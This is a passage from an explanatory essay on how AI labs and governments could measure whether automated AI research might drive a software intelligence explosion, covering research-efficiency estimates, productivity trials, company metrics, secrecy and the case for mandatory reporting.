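Suppose the new methods match the old model's performance with a 27th of the compute. Then efficiency at that size has tripled every year, and if research inputs also tripled every year, r is about 1. If the new methods still need a third of the compute, efficiency has grown by only 44% a year and r is about 0.3. An explosion on fixed chips would then be much less likely. It would still be possible, because the lab wasn't trying to improve 2023-sized runs. The lab could check how much this matters by having a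 team, or a large group of agents, spend a year working only on runs of that size.

Testing methods at today's largest scale requires a frontier training run, which Ho and Whitfill acknowledge very few organisations can afford. A run the size of a 2023 frontier run is much cheaper. Cunningham and colleagues cite growth in training compute of four to five times a year, and at that rate a 2023 run would use roughly a hundredth of the compute of a 2026 run.

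The same approach could test Millidge's claim that most algorithmic progress comes from better data. The lab would train four models, one for each combination of old or new algorithms with old or new data. Ho and Whitfill think a software intelligence explosion could be less likely if new data brought most of the gain even with old algorithms. The probability should fall less if AI had produced the new data and could keep producing better data without human help.

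### How much does a better model help?

Cunningham and colleagues write that tracking the strength of the feedback loop is "arguably the most important empirical exercise" for judging whether acceleration can sustain itself. They would like a randomised trial to measure how much researchers benefit from extra model capability. A lab could randomly assign its staff's tasks to an older or a newer model and compare the results.

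If the models were eight points apart on the Epoch Capabilities Index, the threshold of 15% per point would require the newer one to roughly triple total research effort. If half of that effort came from human and AI labour and half from experiments, labour would have to become about nine times as productive. A 50% gain in labour productivity would be strong evidence that the loop was still too weak.

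Even a perfect trial would not show how much overall progress speeds up when researchers work faster. Anthropic estimated that doubling the pace of overall progress would take a roughly 40-fold productivity gain, about ten times what it had observed. Redwood Research guesses in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* that a fivefold speed-up of labour would be enough, and puts the figure implied by the AI Futures Project's model at around eightfold. Labs could narrow this range by running the same trial on several generations of models and comparing the productivity gains with how fast the next models improved. Redwood Research considers better internal measurements "hard but doable".

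### Figures only the companies have

Outsiders can test finished models, but Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* acknowledges that public benchmarks can't show how much AI speeds up its own development. Much of the missing evidence is in company accounts and research records.

| Figure | Would raise the probability | Would lower it |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute of models since 2024, including post-training | Efficiency has grown faster than research inputs | Hidden compute explains much of the apparent gain |
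| Research spending on people, experiments and running AI | Labs get more progress by shifting money from experiments to AI labour | Labs need ever more experiments as AI labour gets cheaper |
| Share of the gains in efficiency that came from AI | AI makes some of the largest improvements | AI makes only small ones |
| Research tasks that people still do | The list shrinks with every generation of models | The same few tasks stay on it |

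The spending split is especially important because it can change the estimate of r. Suppose a lab spends 30% of its research budget on people, 60% on experiments and 10% on running AI researchers. In a year, people and experimental compute triple, while compute for the AI researchers grows 100-fold. Total research inputs then grow about 4.3-fold. If efficiency tripled that year, r is about 0.76, but leaving out the AI researchers would give an estimate of 1. A larger AI workforce also strengthens the feedback, because each better model improves more of the research. A lab that published only r or only its spending split could easily mislead people about the other.

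The share of advances that AI produces is harder to measure. Suppose AI finds 90 improvements that each raise efficiency by 0.1%, and people find ten that each raise it by 10%. AI has made 90% of the improvements, but they raise efficiency by about 9%, while the ten human ones raise it by about 160%. So a lab would have to estimate the size of each improvement, perhaps by retraining the model without it, and then trace who had the idea and who tested it. Many ideas will have come from both people and AI.

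### What companies already track

Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, proposed 14 metrics. Several concern how well people oversee automated research, and others bear more directly on an explosion:

- **Compute efficiency.** How much less compute a given level of performance takes each year, ideally for both training and running models. It can miss a ceiling: reaching 50% on a test may keep getting cheaper while the best possible score stays at 75%.
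- **Use of compute.** How much goes to training, experiments, AI researchers and customers. If a company's AI researchers use more compute but its customers' use grows just as fast, the company may simply be getting bigger.
- **Compute's share of research spending.** A rising share may mean that AI is replacing people, or only that training runs are getting larger.
- **Researchers' time.** Software could record whether staff spend their days writing code or checking AI's work. It would raise privacy concerns and miss whatever people think about away from the screen.
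- **Number of researchers.** A fall would suggest automation, but the number could also rise until late in the process, because the remaining human work becomes more valuable.

Most of these metrics show automation only after it has happened. Chan, Padarath and colleagues also warn that automating the last human bottleneck, such as setting the research direction, might speed up progress dramatically while barely changing the metrics.

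Anthropic now publishes measurements of how much research AI does, how well people oversee its agents, and how it allocates compute. It warns that the numbers would change if companies agreed to slow down, so they reflect policy as well as what AI can do. Its catalogue of 378 kinds of research task could be much more informative if Anthropic released the rating for each one. If people still led only 20 of them, it would matter a great deal whether those 20 were all minor chores or included deciding which experiments to run. Forecasters would also need to know how many hours each kind of task takes, and whether the same kinds remain unautomated year after year.

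OpenAI reports similar figures, including the speed of experiments and how often people have to step in. According to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), neither company has proposed values of these metrics at which it would limit automation. (Anthropic's safety policy does have a threshold for the overall pace of progress.)

### Secrets and targets

Companies tend to be least willing to publish the most useful figures. Chan, Padarath and colleagues rate compute use as highly commercially sensitive because it reveals a company's resources and how productively it uses them. In 2024, many leading companies stopped disclosing how much compute their main training runs used. A competitor that learned which kind of experiment was getting most of the chips could copy the strategy without repeating the failures that led to it. Anthropic gave this kind of reason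 for redacting METR's evidence.

Headline results reveal less than the underlying evidence. METR's agreement with Anthropic let it publish its main conclusions freely. It could also disclose that Anthropic had removed evidence and whether METR's findings depended on that evidence, so readers could at least see where they had to rely on trust.

Another option is to publish only industry averages. But with three companies, each could use its own figure to work out the total for the other two. An average could also hide one company pulling ahead, which is how an explosion might begin.

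Companies may also change their behaviour or their definitions to get the numbers they want. A company that feared regulation could have someone approve each step of an agent's work without reading it, then call the work a collaboration. A company seeking investors might instead overstate how much its agents do alone. Outside auditors could make this harder by tracing a random sample of recent improvements through the company's records. They could also compare the claimed level of automation with the compute that AI agents used for research, since a company would struggle to fake both.

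### Should governments require reporting?

Chan, Winter and colleagues recommend that policymakers consider requiring companies to report standard measures to governments and independent auditors. The reports would cover what limits progress, how much research AI does, how fast models are improving and how people oversee the AI. They find that existing rules either don't adequately cover AI research inside companies or don't specify what to measure. For example, California requires large developers to describe how they assess catastrophic risks from using their own models internally.

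The main argument for requiring companies to report is that they use new models themselves before anyone else can, so research could speed up a lot without outsiders noticing. CSET's workshop report called automated AI research "a potential source of major strategic surprise". Voluntary reports also let each company choose its own statistics, which makes comparison difficult. Shared measurements would matter even more if companies agreed to slow down. The Decoder reports that Anthropic would slow or pause its work if other leading developers verifiably did the same. Developers could hardly verify that without seeing one another's figures or using an auditor they all trusted.

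Companies already track spending for budgets and taxes, so cost is a weak objection to reporting it. Cost is a stronger objection to recording how every researcher spends the day or tagging every piece of AI-written code. Chan, Winter and colleagues would apply the strictest requirements only to companies whose AI is at the frontier of research ability or above some threshold, which would exempt most small firms from them.

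Security is a more serious concern, because a government database of every leading lab's research spending would be an obvious target for spies. If auditors worked inside the companies, most of the raw data could stay there. Chan, Winter and colleagues compare this arrangement to US nuclear regulation, and Anthropic already plans to give evaluators from several organisations access similar to what its own risk teams have.

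Standardising too early is also a risk. Researchers still disagree about how to measure efficiency, so a law that fixed one method could produce years of precise but unhelpful numbers. A short list of measurements that regulators could revise each year would reduce that risk. Training compute, the spending split and the number of researchers are good candidates, because companies already have most of this information and forecasters need it whichever model they use.

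Confidential reports would improve public forecasts less. A government might learn that r was well above one while everyone else kept using old estimates. It could publish its own probability without the underlying data, but outsiders would have little way to check it.
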